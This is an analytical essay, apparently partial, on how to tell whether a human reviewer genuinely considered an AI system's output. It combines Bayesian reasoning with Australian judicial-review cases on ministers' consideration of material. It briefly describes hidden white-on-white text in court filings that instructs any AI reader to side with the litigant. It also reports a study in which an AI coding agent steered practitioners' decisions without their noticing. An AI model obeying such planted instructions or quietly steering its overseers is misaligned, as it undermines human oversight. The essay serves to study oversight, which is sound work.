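# Evidence that a human overseer actually considered an AI system's output

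## What genuine review is, and why an approval does not prove it

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system produces, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Much of AI governance depends on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, and the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that organisations define and document how their staff do so. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in fields where errors are costly, calls such review a "load-bearing premise" of that governance. When a reviewer agrees with the system, the usual trace is an approval, recorded as a click, a signature or a changed status in a database. This does not prove that the reviewer considered the output, because someone can leave the same trace without studying the matter.

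The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action caseworkers should consider next for a given person. The Home Office describes it as a set of business rules that is "not trained", so it is not a learned AI model, but staff accept or reject its recommendations just as they would a model's. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's data-protection regulator on a freedom-of-information request about the tool, sets out the Home Office's assurances that staff consider each recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting, and that an acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. The campaign group Privacy International later complained to the same regulator. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms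 by the UK Government*, caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

Suppose two caseworkers receive the same recommendation. One reads the person's file, looks for anything that would make the action inappropriate, finds nothing and accepts. The other reads only the top line and accepts. Nobody asks either of them for a reason, so the system records the same entry for both. The Home Office can point to that entry as a human decision, while Privacy International can doubt that anybody thought about the case.

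### Output, reviewer, genuine and nominal review

An output is anything an AI system gives a person to review, such as a recommendation, score, draft, classification or proposed action. The reviewer is the person whose job is to check it. Many writers call this person an "overseer". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, reserves that word for someone who watches a running system and can step in, but doesn't have to take part in every decision. Under that definition, a person who has to click "approve" each time and does so without judgement is not an overseer.

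Review is genuine if the reviewer understands the output and the relevant material and forms their own judgement, which may well be that the output is right. Australian courts look for something close to this, an "active intellectual process". Review is nominal if the reviewer clicks or signs without forming such a judgement. Real reviews can fall anywhere between the two, since people skim and check the parts that worry them, but the distinction makes the question of evidence easier to state.

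Recent writing on AI makes the same distinction in other terms. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, separates ceremonial review, meaning formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. It found that the literature repeatedly mentions a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the same vagueness. Its title, modelled on "greenwashing", describes how writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without examining what the human does.

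*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge independently because they lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. The term describes the arrangement, but a reviewer who has all of these can still click through a case without reading it. This kind of nominal review is much harder to detect from outside, because every condition for genuine review was in place.

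How much work genuine review takes depends on the output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws its lessons from policing, contrasts a narrow tool that returns a score with a general-purpose system that returns a long, fluent analysis. A person reviewing the score isn't expected to check the tool's workings, only to decide whether the result makes sense given wider context that the tool lacks. The long analysis replaces what an analyst would otherwise have written, so checking it means redoing much of the job. The paper concludes that an organisation can get the full time savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. That seems right for a summary of a long file, since a reviewer who hasn't read the file can't see what was left out, but too strong for outputs that are easier to check than to produce, such as a citation the reviewer can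 look up.

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system's output instead of checking it against one's own information and judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Automation bias is one cause of nominal review, along with overwork and having no power to say no. It can also distort an otherwise genuine review, because a person who has seen the machine's answer may weigh the evidence with that answer in mind. The same work lists countermeasures that include making reviewers commit to a view before they see the recommendation, auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and asking for a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. According to Privacy International, IPIC asks for reasons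 for only one of the two.

### Opportunity, occurrence and effectiveness

Whether a person considered the output is a question about occurrence, but people often answer it with evidence about opportunity or effectiveness. Opportunity is whether the person could have considered the output, and effectiveness is whether considering it did any good.

The opportunity to review an output depends on being able to see what shaped it, as well as having enough time. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, cites an American case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in court filings, instructing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The court was not using AI on the filings, so the hidden text had no effect. But if a clerk had been checking an AI summary of the filings, the clerk could have read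 every visible word and still missed the instruction that shaped the summary.

Genuine reviews fairly often fail to prevent errors, sometimes for mundane reasons. Hopkins also describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found the fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. Somebody filed the uncorrected draft anyway. If his account is true, the review was genuine but did not keep the fabricated authorities out of the filing.

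*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and only 12.5% of them mentioned, without being asked, that the system had got worse. One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, that group got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This was a laboratory task on a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. Even so, an accurate record that each physician in the first group had formed an independent view would have been little evidence that they could catch the AI's mistakes.

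If a system is nearly always right, the decisions a reviewer approves without checking will also nearly always be right, so good results are not evidence that anyone reviewed them.

### What a single approval is worth

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if review was genuine than if it was nominal. That ratio of probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives it its place:

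posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | genuine) / P(evidence | nominal)

The prior odds are the odds that the review was genuine before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. P(evidence | genuine) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the review was genuine. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

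Suppose an AI system errs in 2% of cases, and a genuine reviewer catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct output. That reviewer rejects 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of outputs and approves the other 98.4%. A nominal reviewer approves everything. The likelihood ratio of one approval, genuine to nominal, is therefore 0.984 / 1 = 0.984. An approval is almost no evidence, and it slightly lowers the probability that the review was genuine, from 50% to 49.6% for someone who began at even odds.

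Knowing whether the output was correct changes what we can infer from an approval. The table uses the same two reviewers, and its last three rows assume we know this.

| What happened | Probability if genuine | Probability if nominal | Likelihood ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, correctness unknown | 0.984 | 1 | 0.984 | 49.6% |
| Approval of a correct output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
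| Approval of a wrong output | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Rejection of a wrong output | 0.8 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

With these reviewers, the ratio for a bare approval is 1 minus the product of the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate. The ratio is 0.84 if the AI errs in 20% of cases and 0.9992 if it errs in 0.1%. An approval therefore becomes weaker evidence about the reviewer as the AI gets more accurate.

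High approval rates in practice are ambiguous in the same way. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged either because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial, and that the two should not be conflated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but the company also takes the figure as a sign that review can become a habit. A long run of approvals is more informative than a single approval, but only when combined with some estimate of how often the system was wrong.

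When an approval records nothing about the review behind it, an auditor's estimate of whether the reviewer considered the output depends mostly on a prior based on the circumstances. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. An auditor who knows that a team is in that position should start well below even odds that any given output was considered, and signatures on individual cases, however many, give little reason to raise that estimate.

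### Evidence that rules review out, and evidence that supports it

Some evidence, such as how long a reviewer keeps a file open, can count heavily in only one direction. Suppose a file takes at least twenty minutes to read, and that, to use invented figures, 95% of genuine reviews keep it open that long, as do 30% of nominal ones, because people open a file and go to lunch. A review shorter than twenty minutes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07, which lowers a 50% chance of genuine review to about 7%. A longer one has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, which raises the same 50% to only 76%. Too short a review therefore comes close to ruling out genuine review, unless the reviewer had already read the material elsewhere or been briefed on it, while a longer one mainly shows that the reviewer had time to read the file.

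A caught error, unlike an approval, is strong support for genuine review, because it is hard to find a real mistake without looking. Failing to find one may only mean that there was nothing to find. The unlimited ratio in the table depends on a nominal reviewer who never rejects anything. If that reviewer rejects one output in a thousand at random, a caught error has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.001, or 800, which is still close to conclusive for that case. If they reject one in ten to look diligent, the ratio falls to 8. A rejection that nobody checks for correctness would then count *against* genuine review, since the genuine reviewer in the example rejects only 1.6% of outputs and this one rejects 10%. In these terms, faking evidence means making it more probable under nominal review.

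The main kinds of evidence differ in how they hold up to this:

- The time available, set against the amount of material, allows a reading-time inference, the conclusion that a person could not have considered it all.
- Computer timestamps can tighten that inference from the hours in a diary to the seconds between opening a case and deciding it.
- The text of the decision may contain reasoning that the output lacked, or repeat a mistake that a careful reader would have removed.
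- An oversight log is a record of review events: who saw which output, when, and what they decided.
- Interaction telemetry is a finer record of behaviour during review, such as scrolling, opened documents, mouse movement or gaze.
- A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation puts among real outputs to see whether the reviewer catches it.
- The override rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, and it describes a run of cases rather than any one of them.

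The reviewer's own account is the most natural evidence to ask for, but there is now experimental reason to treat it with caution. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and then made a policy recommendation. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following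 the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible, but neither the trial nor the participants' explanations distinguish those whom the agent persuaded from those who simply went along.

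## The legal standard: what counts as considering, and who must prove it

An approval alone is almost no evidence that the person who gave it thought about the matter, yet courts regularly have to decide whether they did. Australian judges have worked on this problem for almost forty years, mostly in disputes over visas and Aboriginal land. These disputes reach them through judicial review, in which a court decides only whether an official acted lawfully. If a statute requires a minister to consider certain material before using a power, and the minister did not, the court can set the decision aside however sensible it was. The judges have therefore had to work out what considering involves, and which side loses if nobody can show whether it happened.

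### From Khan to an "active intellectual process"

Australian lawyers still use the phrase "proper, genuine and realistic consideration", which comes from *Khan v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1987). According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Justice Gummow was describing what an official owes to a person whose case falls under a government policy. The official may follow the policy, but must give the person's own case this kind of consideration and be willing to make an exception where the facts call for one. An official who sees that the rule points to refusal and refuses without looking further has not done this, even if refusal was the right answer. Lawyers later used the phrase in challenges that had little to do with policies, where it caused more trouble.

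The Federal Court of Australia defined considering in *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, had banned work on a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years to protect an area significant to Aboriginal people. The statute required him first to consider an expert's report and the "representations" attached to it, which were more than 400 written submissions from the public. The submissions reached his Canberra office on the morning of Friday 8 July 1994, while he was in or near Sydney. He declared the ban late the next morning, a day before earlier emergency orders ran out. He had read the report, and his staff had faxed him two documents from the submissions. For the rest, he relied on an adviser, who told him that the report reflected their contents.

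Chief Justice Black started from the dictionary definition and concluded that considering a submission "involves an active intellectual process" directed at it. Justice Burchett required the minister to understand the facts and arguments in the documents and then evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel required the minister to turn his mind to what the documents said and understand who was saying it, but left him free to decide how much weight to give them. All three held that the minister had not considered the submissions. His lawyers had argued that the court should interpret the duty more narrowly to allow for urgency. Black accepted that the effort needed varies with a submission's length, content and relevance, but did not accept that the minister could do less because he was short of time.

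Kiefel was Chief Justice of Australia's highest court, the High Court, when she and three colleagues reused her words from *Tickner* with little change in their joint judgment in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). A man from South Sudan had lost his visa after a prison sentence for assault. He asked the government to restore it, writing that he would face persecution, torture and death if it sent him back. The official who refused noted this claim but did not decide whether it was true, because the man could still apply for a protection visa and somebody would assess the claim then. The four judges held that an official in this position "must read, identify, understand and evaluate the representations". They found that this official had done so. The official had recorded it in the written reasons, which identified the claim accurately.

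The official could therefore consider the claim and still leave it undecided. Justice Edelman dissented in a judgment he titled "A sentence of death" (Honnery, 2022, *Justice deferred*). The majority's reading makes the legal test less demanding than it first sounds. The official must take in what the person says and decide what to do about it, but may decide to leave it to somebody else.

### Keeping the test away from the merits

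Judges worry about applying words such as "proper" and "genuine" because these words are matters of degree. Suppose a judge thinks that a deportation is cruel to the man's children. The judge has no power to reverse it for that reason, but could say that nobody who had *properly* considered the children would have deported their father, and set the decision aside for lack of consideration. The finding would appear to be about the official's thinking but would rest on the judge's own view of the result. Lawyers call reconsidering the result "merits review", and Australian courts have no authority to do this under the name of judicial review.

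In *M1* the High Court repeated a warning from earlier cases that these labels could become "a kind of general warrant" for judges to scrutinise any decision they disliked. It kept the labels but limited their use. An official need not deal with claims that the person never clearly made, or make a finding of fact on every claim, and the effort required depends on how long, clear and relevant the material is. The errors that still count are fairly concrete, such as overlooking a relevant fact, missing a substantial argument that the person clearly put forward, or misunderstanding the person's case or the law. A court can often detect these by comparing the official's reasons with the material, without asking whether the decision was a good one. *Carrascalao* adds a much older caution that judges should not read an official's reasons "with an eye keenly attuned to the perception of error".

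These limits fit what the evidence can support. People who think hard about a case still get it wrong, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did, so a poor result is weak evidence that nobody considered the matter. Under these limits, however, an official who reads everything and gives it no weight will usually pass the test. An official who reads nothing and signs competent reasons that someone else wrote will usually pass too, unless a challenger can prove what happened.

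### Relying on someone else's summary

*Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*, a 1986 High Court case about a minister's power to recommend grants of land to Aboriginal people, is the usual starting point for what ministers may leave to others. Justice Brennan accepted that analysing and summarising material is part of a government department's job, and that a minister who relies on the result has not handed over the decision. But the minister must have in mind the "salient facts", those so important that nobody could say the matter had been properly considered without them. If the department leaves out such a fact, the minister's ignorance of it does not make the decision valid. Chief Justice Gibbs likewise concluded that a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact has failed to take that fact into account.

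The three judges in *Tickner* had to apply this to a statute that required the minister to consider the submissions personally, and they differed on how much staff could help. Burchett allowed staff to help the minister find out what the submissions contained, but not to tell him what they were worth. Black allowed staff to sort the submissions, group identical ones and summarise technical material such as financial documents. He thought some submissions might be "quite capable of effective summary", but that the minister had to see those that made their point through photographs or layout.

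Kiefel seems the strictest of the judges in one passage, where she wrote that a "mere summary" could not be enough because the minister would then be considering "someone else's view" of the submissions. In another passage, she said that he need not personally read each submission, as long as his staff gave him a full account of what was in them. The judges in *Carrascalao* quoted the first passage and thought that she might have disagreed with her colleagues. The High Court later quoted the second in support of relying on staff.

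The passages are easier to reconcile if the important difference is between an account of what a document contains and a verdict on it. Tickner had received mostly a verdict. His adviser told him that the report adequately reflected the submissions, which gave him nothing to evaluate except her opinion. The same thing happened with two appendices about Aboriginal women's traditions, which came in sealed envelopes marked not to be read by men. A female adviser read them and assured him that they contained nothing that failed to support the report. His reason for not looking was understandable, but Black held that this was not consideration either, and Burchett suggested that he could have asked the Prime Minister to appoint a woman to act in his place.

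The High Court of Australia dealt with summaries most fully in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American citizen with an Australian partner, had lost his visa and asked for it back. The minister could have left the case to an official but chose to decide it himself. His department gave him a 13-page submission summarising McQueen's case, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing him, and 213 pages of original documents, including letters and certificates. The minister signed the draft, and the proof of this was a photograph of a ring binder lying open on somebody's lap in a car.

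The reasons the minister signed stated that he had considered McQueen's representations and documents. The trial judge found that he had read only the summary and the draft. Three appeal judges agreed, and the minister no longer disputed the finding by the time the case reached the High Court. Both lower courts had set the decision aside. They reasoned that a person in McQueen's position is trying to persuade the minister, and that someone else's summary can convey the information but leave out what makes it persuasive. One of their examples was McQueen's handwritten answer about what he stood to lose, including the chance to raise his children, which might affect a reader differently in the original.

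All seven High Court judges disagreed. They did not doubt that the originals might leave a different impression, but held that this possibility alone was not an error of law. A minister may read only the summary if the material is suitable for summarising and the summary is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content". Five of the judges attributed Black's stricter approach in *Tickner* to the wording of the statute in that case, which had no equivalent in McQueen's case. The other two added that "read" in the *M1* formula could not mean that a decision is invalid whenever the official has not read the originals.

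McQueen proved that the minister had not opened the documents and that the statement in the signed reasons was inaccurate, but he still lost. Proof that someone never read a file shows a failure to consider only if that person had to read the file. The same limit applies to arguments that a decision was made too quickly. The department gave the minister 241 pages, but the law required him to take in only the 28 he read, so a challenger would have to show that he spent too little time to take in 28 pages.

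The ruling is realistic about how ministers work, and requiring them to read everything would probably lead to more false claims that they had. But under the ruling, the minister's consideration is only as good as the department's summary. To address this, the law treats the department's mistakes as the minister's own, which gives the person affected a remedy afterwards if they can find the mistake.

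### What makes a summary deficient

A summary always leaves something out, so an omission alone does not make it deficient. *Carrascalao* and *McQueen* between them identify several faults or circumstances that can prevent a decision-maker from relying on one:

- The summary omits or misstates something important enough that ignoring it amounts to ignoring the person's case.
- It reports an argument in a way that drains the argument of its force. The judges in *Carrascalao* thought this a greater risk with arguments than with assertions of fact.
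- The original conveys meaning through its form, as with Black's photographs, and the summary does not reproduce it.
- The summary tells the decision-maker to look at a particular document. Five of the judges in *McQueen* said that the minister must then at least turn his mind to whether to look. The other two thought that even a direction of this kind might turn out to be superfluous, if the summary had left out nothing that mattered.
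- The statute itself requires the decision-maker to read the originals.

In *McQueen*, Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones also listed differences that do not count for this purpose: fine shades of emphasis, changes of wording, typing in place of handwriting, and some loss of tone or emotional impact. They held that the challenger must show a serious fault by identifying what the minister missed by reading the summary instead of the original material, and explaining why it mattered so much. McQueen had not done this. He did not contend that the summary misdescribed anything or left out any particular representation. He argued only that it failed to convey the "full sense and content" of what he had sent, which, as the other five judges observed, is true of any summary.

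To do better, a challenger needs both the summary and the originals. With only the final decision, they cannot tell whether the decision-maker saw a fair account of the case, or whether a fact missing from the reasons was also missing from the summary. The court in *Carrascalao* also noted that a materially deficient summary may support an inference that the minister did not conduct the decision-making properly. This is separate from the rule that the minister is responsible for his department's omissions.

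### Who has to prove it

The person who challenges the decision bears the onus of proof. The Federal Court said in *Carrascalao* that a finding that a minister did not engage in an active intellectual process "will not lightly be made" and needs clear evidence. That evidence need not be direct, because direct evidence hardly ever exists. The court considers all the circumstances, including how much material there was and what the decision-maker already knew, and draws reasonable inferences. In *Carrascalao*, it made the finding against the minister, largely because of how little time he had.

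The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weakest. The two caseworkers leave identical entries in a database, though one read the file and the other read only the top line. The likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the entry is almost no evidence of whether anyone considered the case. Both decisions therefore stand if the person affected must prove that nobody did, but both would fall if the government had to prove that somebody did.

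*Tickner* shows what it takes to discharge the onus. The trial judge found it probable that the minister had not considered the submissions at all, and based this on several facts together:

- Neither the declaration nor the first written reasons for it mentioned the submissions.
- The submissions had arrived only the day before, and his diary for that day was full.
- The adviser spent three days in the witness box, and under cross-examination her account of discussing the submissions with him became "vague and nebulous".
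- A briefing note told the minister that he had to see that the submissions were "received and acknowledged", with no mention of considering them.

The evidence on the other side was a television interview in which the minister said he had based his decision on the report and "all the other representations that were made to me". The appeal judges did not think this outweighed the adviser's much more detailed evidence of what had happened.

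Kiefel said she did not understand the trial judge to have treated any one of these facts as conclusive. The facts are also not fully independent. If the minister's staff believed that he only had to receive the submissions, that would explain both the briefing note and what was left out of the reasons, which staff had prepared while he was overseas. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for those two facts as if they were independent would therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. The shortage of time is more separate, because it would have made consideration difficult whether or not his staff understood the law.

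### When the decision-maker does not give evidence

Ministers know best whether they read the papers, but they seldom testify. Under *Jones v Dunkel*, a 1959 decision of the High Court of Australia, a court may more readily draw an inference against a party that could have called a witness who knows the truth about a disputed fact, but did not and gave no explanation. The inference must already be available from other evidence, and the failure to call the witness cannot substitute for that evidence.

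In the 1996 Douglas case, the Federal Court of Australia applied this rule to a minister who gave no evidence about what he had read. In April 1994, three months before the Hindmarsh Island declaration, the minister for Aboriginal affairs stopped Malcolm and Valerie Douglas from extending a crocodile farm near Broome, in Western Australia. The same statute applied, so he again had to consider both a report and the submissions attached to it. The report went to his home by fax on the evening of 31 March. The submissions, which filled five lever arch files, went to his office the next day, Good Friday. An adviser spent most of the Easter period reading them. There was no evidence that the minister was in the office before 5 April, and he signed on the 6th.

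The minister's written reasons listed the submissions and stated that he had considered everything listed. Under cross-examination, the adviser said the list covered material the minister had seen "at some stage", and not all of it would have been in front of him in the days before the decision. After that, the appeal judges gave the written reasons no weight. The adviser did not know whether the minister had read the files and could speak only of the minister's practice of reading everything. The two had not discussed the submissions, and nobody had written a summary.

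During the trial it became clear that the minister's own evidence might matter, but when the hearing resumed after a break of a few weeks, his lawyers called no witnesses. The trial judge thought the case "close to the borderline" and found against him, and the appeal judges agreed. They said that "opposing inferences can be more confidently drawn" when the one person who could contradict them has chosen not to, although his silence was not positive proof that he had not read the files.

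How much an official's silence should count depends on how often officials who had read the files would testify that they had. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of ministers who had read the files would swear a statement saying so, and that 10% of those who had not would swear one anyway. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44, and lowers a 50% chance of genuine consideration to about 31%. If ministers almost never testify, and the figures are 5% and 1%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.99 and the chance falls only to 49%.

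In a 1986 immigration case that the Douglas judgment quotes, a lawyer for the government argued that ministers could not do their jobs if they had to spend substantial time in court being cross-examined about their decisions. Justice Pincus saw some force in this but still found it hard, "in the absence of their author", to resist drawing inferences from the minister's notes. In Douglas, the minister's silence supported a stronger inference than usual, because both sides knew exactly which question was open and the minister had weeks to answer it.

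On the invented figures, a minister's silence would lower the probability of genuine consideration even if there were no other evidence, but under *Jones v Dunkel* a court cannot rely on silence alone. If it could, anyone could force a minister to testify simply by alleging that he had not read the papers. A challenger therefore still loses if the only evidence is a signature and the minister's refusal to discuss it. The Douglases could also show that there were five files of submissions and that the minister had at most a few days to read them.

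## Inferring consideration from the minutes a minister had

The Douglases won largely because the minister had too few days to read five files. Australian judges have since used emails and handwritten signing times to draw the same inference about reading time from periods of minutes. The leading cases involve immigration ministers who cancelled visas because of the holders' criminal records or associations. A minister can do this in the national interest without first hearing from the visa holder, but must decide personally.

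### Forty-three minutes for two cases

In 2016 Australia's immigration minister cancelled the visas of two men with long criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. Mr Taulahi had come from Tonga at 12 and Mr Carrascalao from East Timor at seven, and both had children who were Australian citizens. At 4:15 pm on 14 December, the Federal Court set the cancellations aside because of legal errors and ordered the men's immediate release. About four hours later, before officials had released either man, the minister cancelled both visas again. The men went back to court and argued that he could not have considered their cases in the time he had.

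In *Carrascalao*, the Federal Court of Australia reconstructed the evening from emails, phone records and the times that the minister had written on the forms:

- At 7:37 pm an official emailed Carrascalao's file, about 370 pages, to the minister's office in Brisbane.
- At 7:43 pm the official sent Taulahi's file, about 330 pages.
- At 7:49 pm a member of the minister's staff texted the department that he should have it "sorted in 40 min".
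- At 8:03 pm the same staff member rang to report typing errors in the Carrascalao documents, and the official sent corrected ones at 8:08.
- At 8:18 pm the minister signed the decision to cancel Taulahi's visa.
- At 8:25 pm he signed the decision to cancel Carrascalao's.

The judges allowed five minutes for staff to print and collate each file. On that assumption, Carrascalao's file reached the minister no earlier than 7:42 and Taulahi's no earlier than 7:48. Nobody gave evidence of how he had divided his time. If he worked on Taulahi's file from the moment it arrived until he signed, he had 30 minutes for it and 13 for Carrascalao's, six before Taulahi's file arrived and seven after he had finished with it. In total, he had at most 43 minutes for both men. Even this is generous, because it assumes that he received each file as soon as it was ready, and it includes the time he spent circling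 options and filling in dates by hand.

The minister could have started earlier if he had seen drafts. The judges inferred that he had not, because a senior official had told colleagues that afternoon not to show him drafts or discuss them with him.

The court did not require him to read all 700 pages. At a minimum, he had to understand the department's two submissions, which were 13 and 9 pages long, and decide whether he needed to look at the attachments. He also had to review the reasons that the department had drafted for him, which added another 19 pages. A person can read these 41 pages in 43 minutes, so the finding depended on how much thought the decisions needed as well as on how much there was to read. Several other facts counted against the minister:

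- He was in a hurry. The court had ordered the men's release, and his office had a policy of trying to keep such people in detention. His chief of staff had written to the department about "the importance the Minister attaches to the success of this policy".
- The stakes were high, and the men had no right to be heard. Afterwards they could ask him to reverse the decision only by arguing about their character, so they could never rely on, say, the effect on their children.
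- He had decided both cases seven or eight months earlier, which might have saved him some time, but there was no evidence of how much he remembered. The cases had also changed. He had previously relied on confidential information that he was no longer using, and Carrascalao's solicitor had sent new material.
- He signed both sets of draft reasons without altering them.
- Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, so under *Jones v Dunkel* the court could draw the inference more confidently.

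The minister signed reasons stating that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me". The judges accepted that he might have believed this, but did not treat his belief as conclusive. The wording of the reasons also counted against him, because the drafters had included many statements that he had noted, accepted, considered or recognised some particular matter. The judges took each statement as a claim that he had thought about the matter and reached a view, which they reasoned would have taken considerable time for so many matters. The drafters had probably meant the statements to protect the decision, but they made it harder to believe that 43 minutes was enough.

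### Why the narrower complaint failed

Both men also complained that the minister had not considered the material their solicitors sent that day. Taulahi's solicitor emailed the material at 6:12 pm to addresses that nobody was watching closely in the evening, and staff did not see it until the next day. The court held that the minister did not have to consider unsolicited material that neither he nor his department knew about.

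Carrascalao's material, a letter from his solicitor and two attached letters, each a page and a half long, did reach the minister, summarised by the department. Carrascalao argued that the minister had paid it only lip service, because the reasons mentioned his promise to stay away from motorcycle clubs but not whether the promise was reliable. The court held that he had not proved this. He had not found any fault in the department's summary, and the judges would not apply what they had inferred about the whole file to such a small part of it. Three letters can easily be read in forty-three minutes, even though that is too little time to weigh two people's futures properly.

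Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, agrees that the decisions had to be set aside but finds the judgment inconsistent. He argues that once the court had found that the minister did not properly consider either case as a whole, it could not logically hold that the minister had considered parts of them, as it did for five other complaints. He adds that, with so little time available, the judges had no logical way to know whether the minister had looked at the letters.

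The best reply relies on the onus of proof. If nobody could know whether the minister read the letters, Carrascalao could not prove that the minister hadn't read them, so Carrascalao had to lose on that point. The court's wording fits this reading, since it said that Carrascalao had not discharged his onus. There is also no contradiction in considering part of a case but not the whole, as someone would who read three letters carefully and signed without looking at anything else.

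Donnelly's objection is even weaker against the court's rulings on whether the decisions were reasonable. Those rulings dealt with whether a minister could reasonably have reached such conclusions from the material, which a judge can decide without knowing how hard this minister thought.

He has a better point about another complaint. The men argued that the minister had failed to consider whether it was in the national interest to act without hearing from them. The court held that the minister "did consider" this, citing only a sentence in each set of signed reasons, though earlier in the judgment it had refused to accept the signed claim of full consideration. It could have avoided this inconsistency and still rejected the complaint by holding that the men had not proved the minister's failure to consider the question.

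### When the minister began reading

In *Carrascalao*, the minister could not have started before the files arrived. Later cases were harder because he had the papers before the court quashed his earlier decision and might have read them while he waited. In *Burgess* (2018), he cancelled a visa about 20 minutes after the court's order. Officials told his office only after the order that he could now consider the matter, and nobody from the office gave evidence. The judge inferred that he had not looked at the papers before then, had spent no more than 15 minutes on them, and could not have considered them properly.

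*Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), in the Federal Court of Australia, was a closer case of the same kind. Frederick Chetcuti came from Malta at the age of two and served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. On 14 August 2017, staff put about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 am. An official emailed the office at 10:14 that the court had quashed the earlier visa cancellation, and the minister signed a new one at 10:25. He therefore spent at most 11 minutes on the case if he waited for the email, or at most 69 if he started when the papers arrived.

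The minister's lawyers conceded that 11 minutes would not have been enough, and did not argue that he could have read only the summary. The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment. The dispute was therefore about when the minister started, and the evidence was mixed. A staff member had noted in the document system that the papers were for him to consider "while awaiting notification", which would have made sense because he had agreed to the court's order and knew it was coming. But the department had asked him in its submission to consider the case after the court proceedings had ended, and his office was told in the 10:14 email that he was "now able to consider the submission".

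The signed decision also contained a false statement. It began with the words "I have considered all information before me provided by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti in connection with the possible cancellation. There was no such information, because nobody had told Chetcuti that the minister was considering a new decision.

Two of the three appeal judges found it more likely than not that the minister had started after 10:14. They thought a minister who had taken enough time would probably have noticed the false statement and corrected it. They also drew an inference from the government's failure to call the liaison officer in the minister's office, who could probably have said when the minister began, so they did not have to decide what to make of the minister's own silence. A minister may be too busy to spend a day in court, but that does not explain why none of his staff could testify.

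Justice O'Callaghan disagreed. He thought the false statement was standard wording that nobody had deleted, and that it was no evidence of how long the minister had spent on the papers. He thought it likely that the minister had read them while waiting for the order, and he would have let the decision stand.

O'Callaghan seems right that the statement is weak evidence about time. People often sign standard wording without checking it, even when they have read everything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of ministers who spent 11 minutes on the papers would miss the error, as would 70% of those who spent an hour. The likelihood ratio for missing it is then 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78, which lowers a 50% chance of the longer review to about 44%. The false statement does more to undermine the minister's claim of full consideration. If he signed one sentence about what he had considered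 without noticing that it was untrue, his signature under another is weak evidence that it is true.

### An hour for 160 pages

The court published its decision in Chetcuti's favour on 2 July 2019, and a different minister cancelled his visa again the same day. This time the department had supplied the papers on 28 June, before the judgment. The decision record gave a starting time of 1 pm on 1 July, and the minister signed at about 2:56 pm the next day. Shortly after 5 pm, an official emailed his office to confirm the total time he had spent on the case, and an adviser replied that it was one hour.

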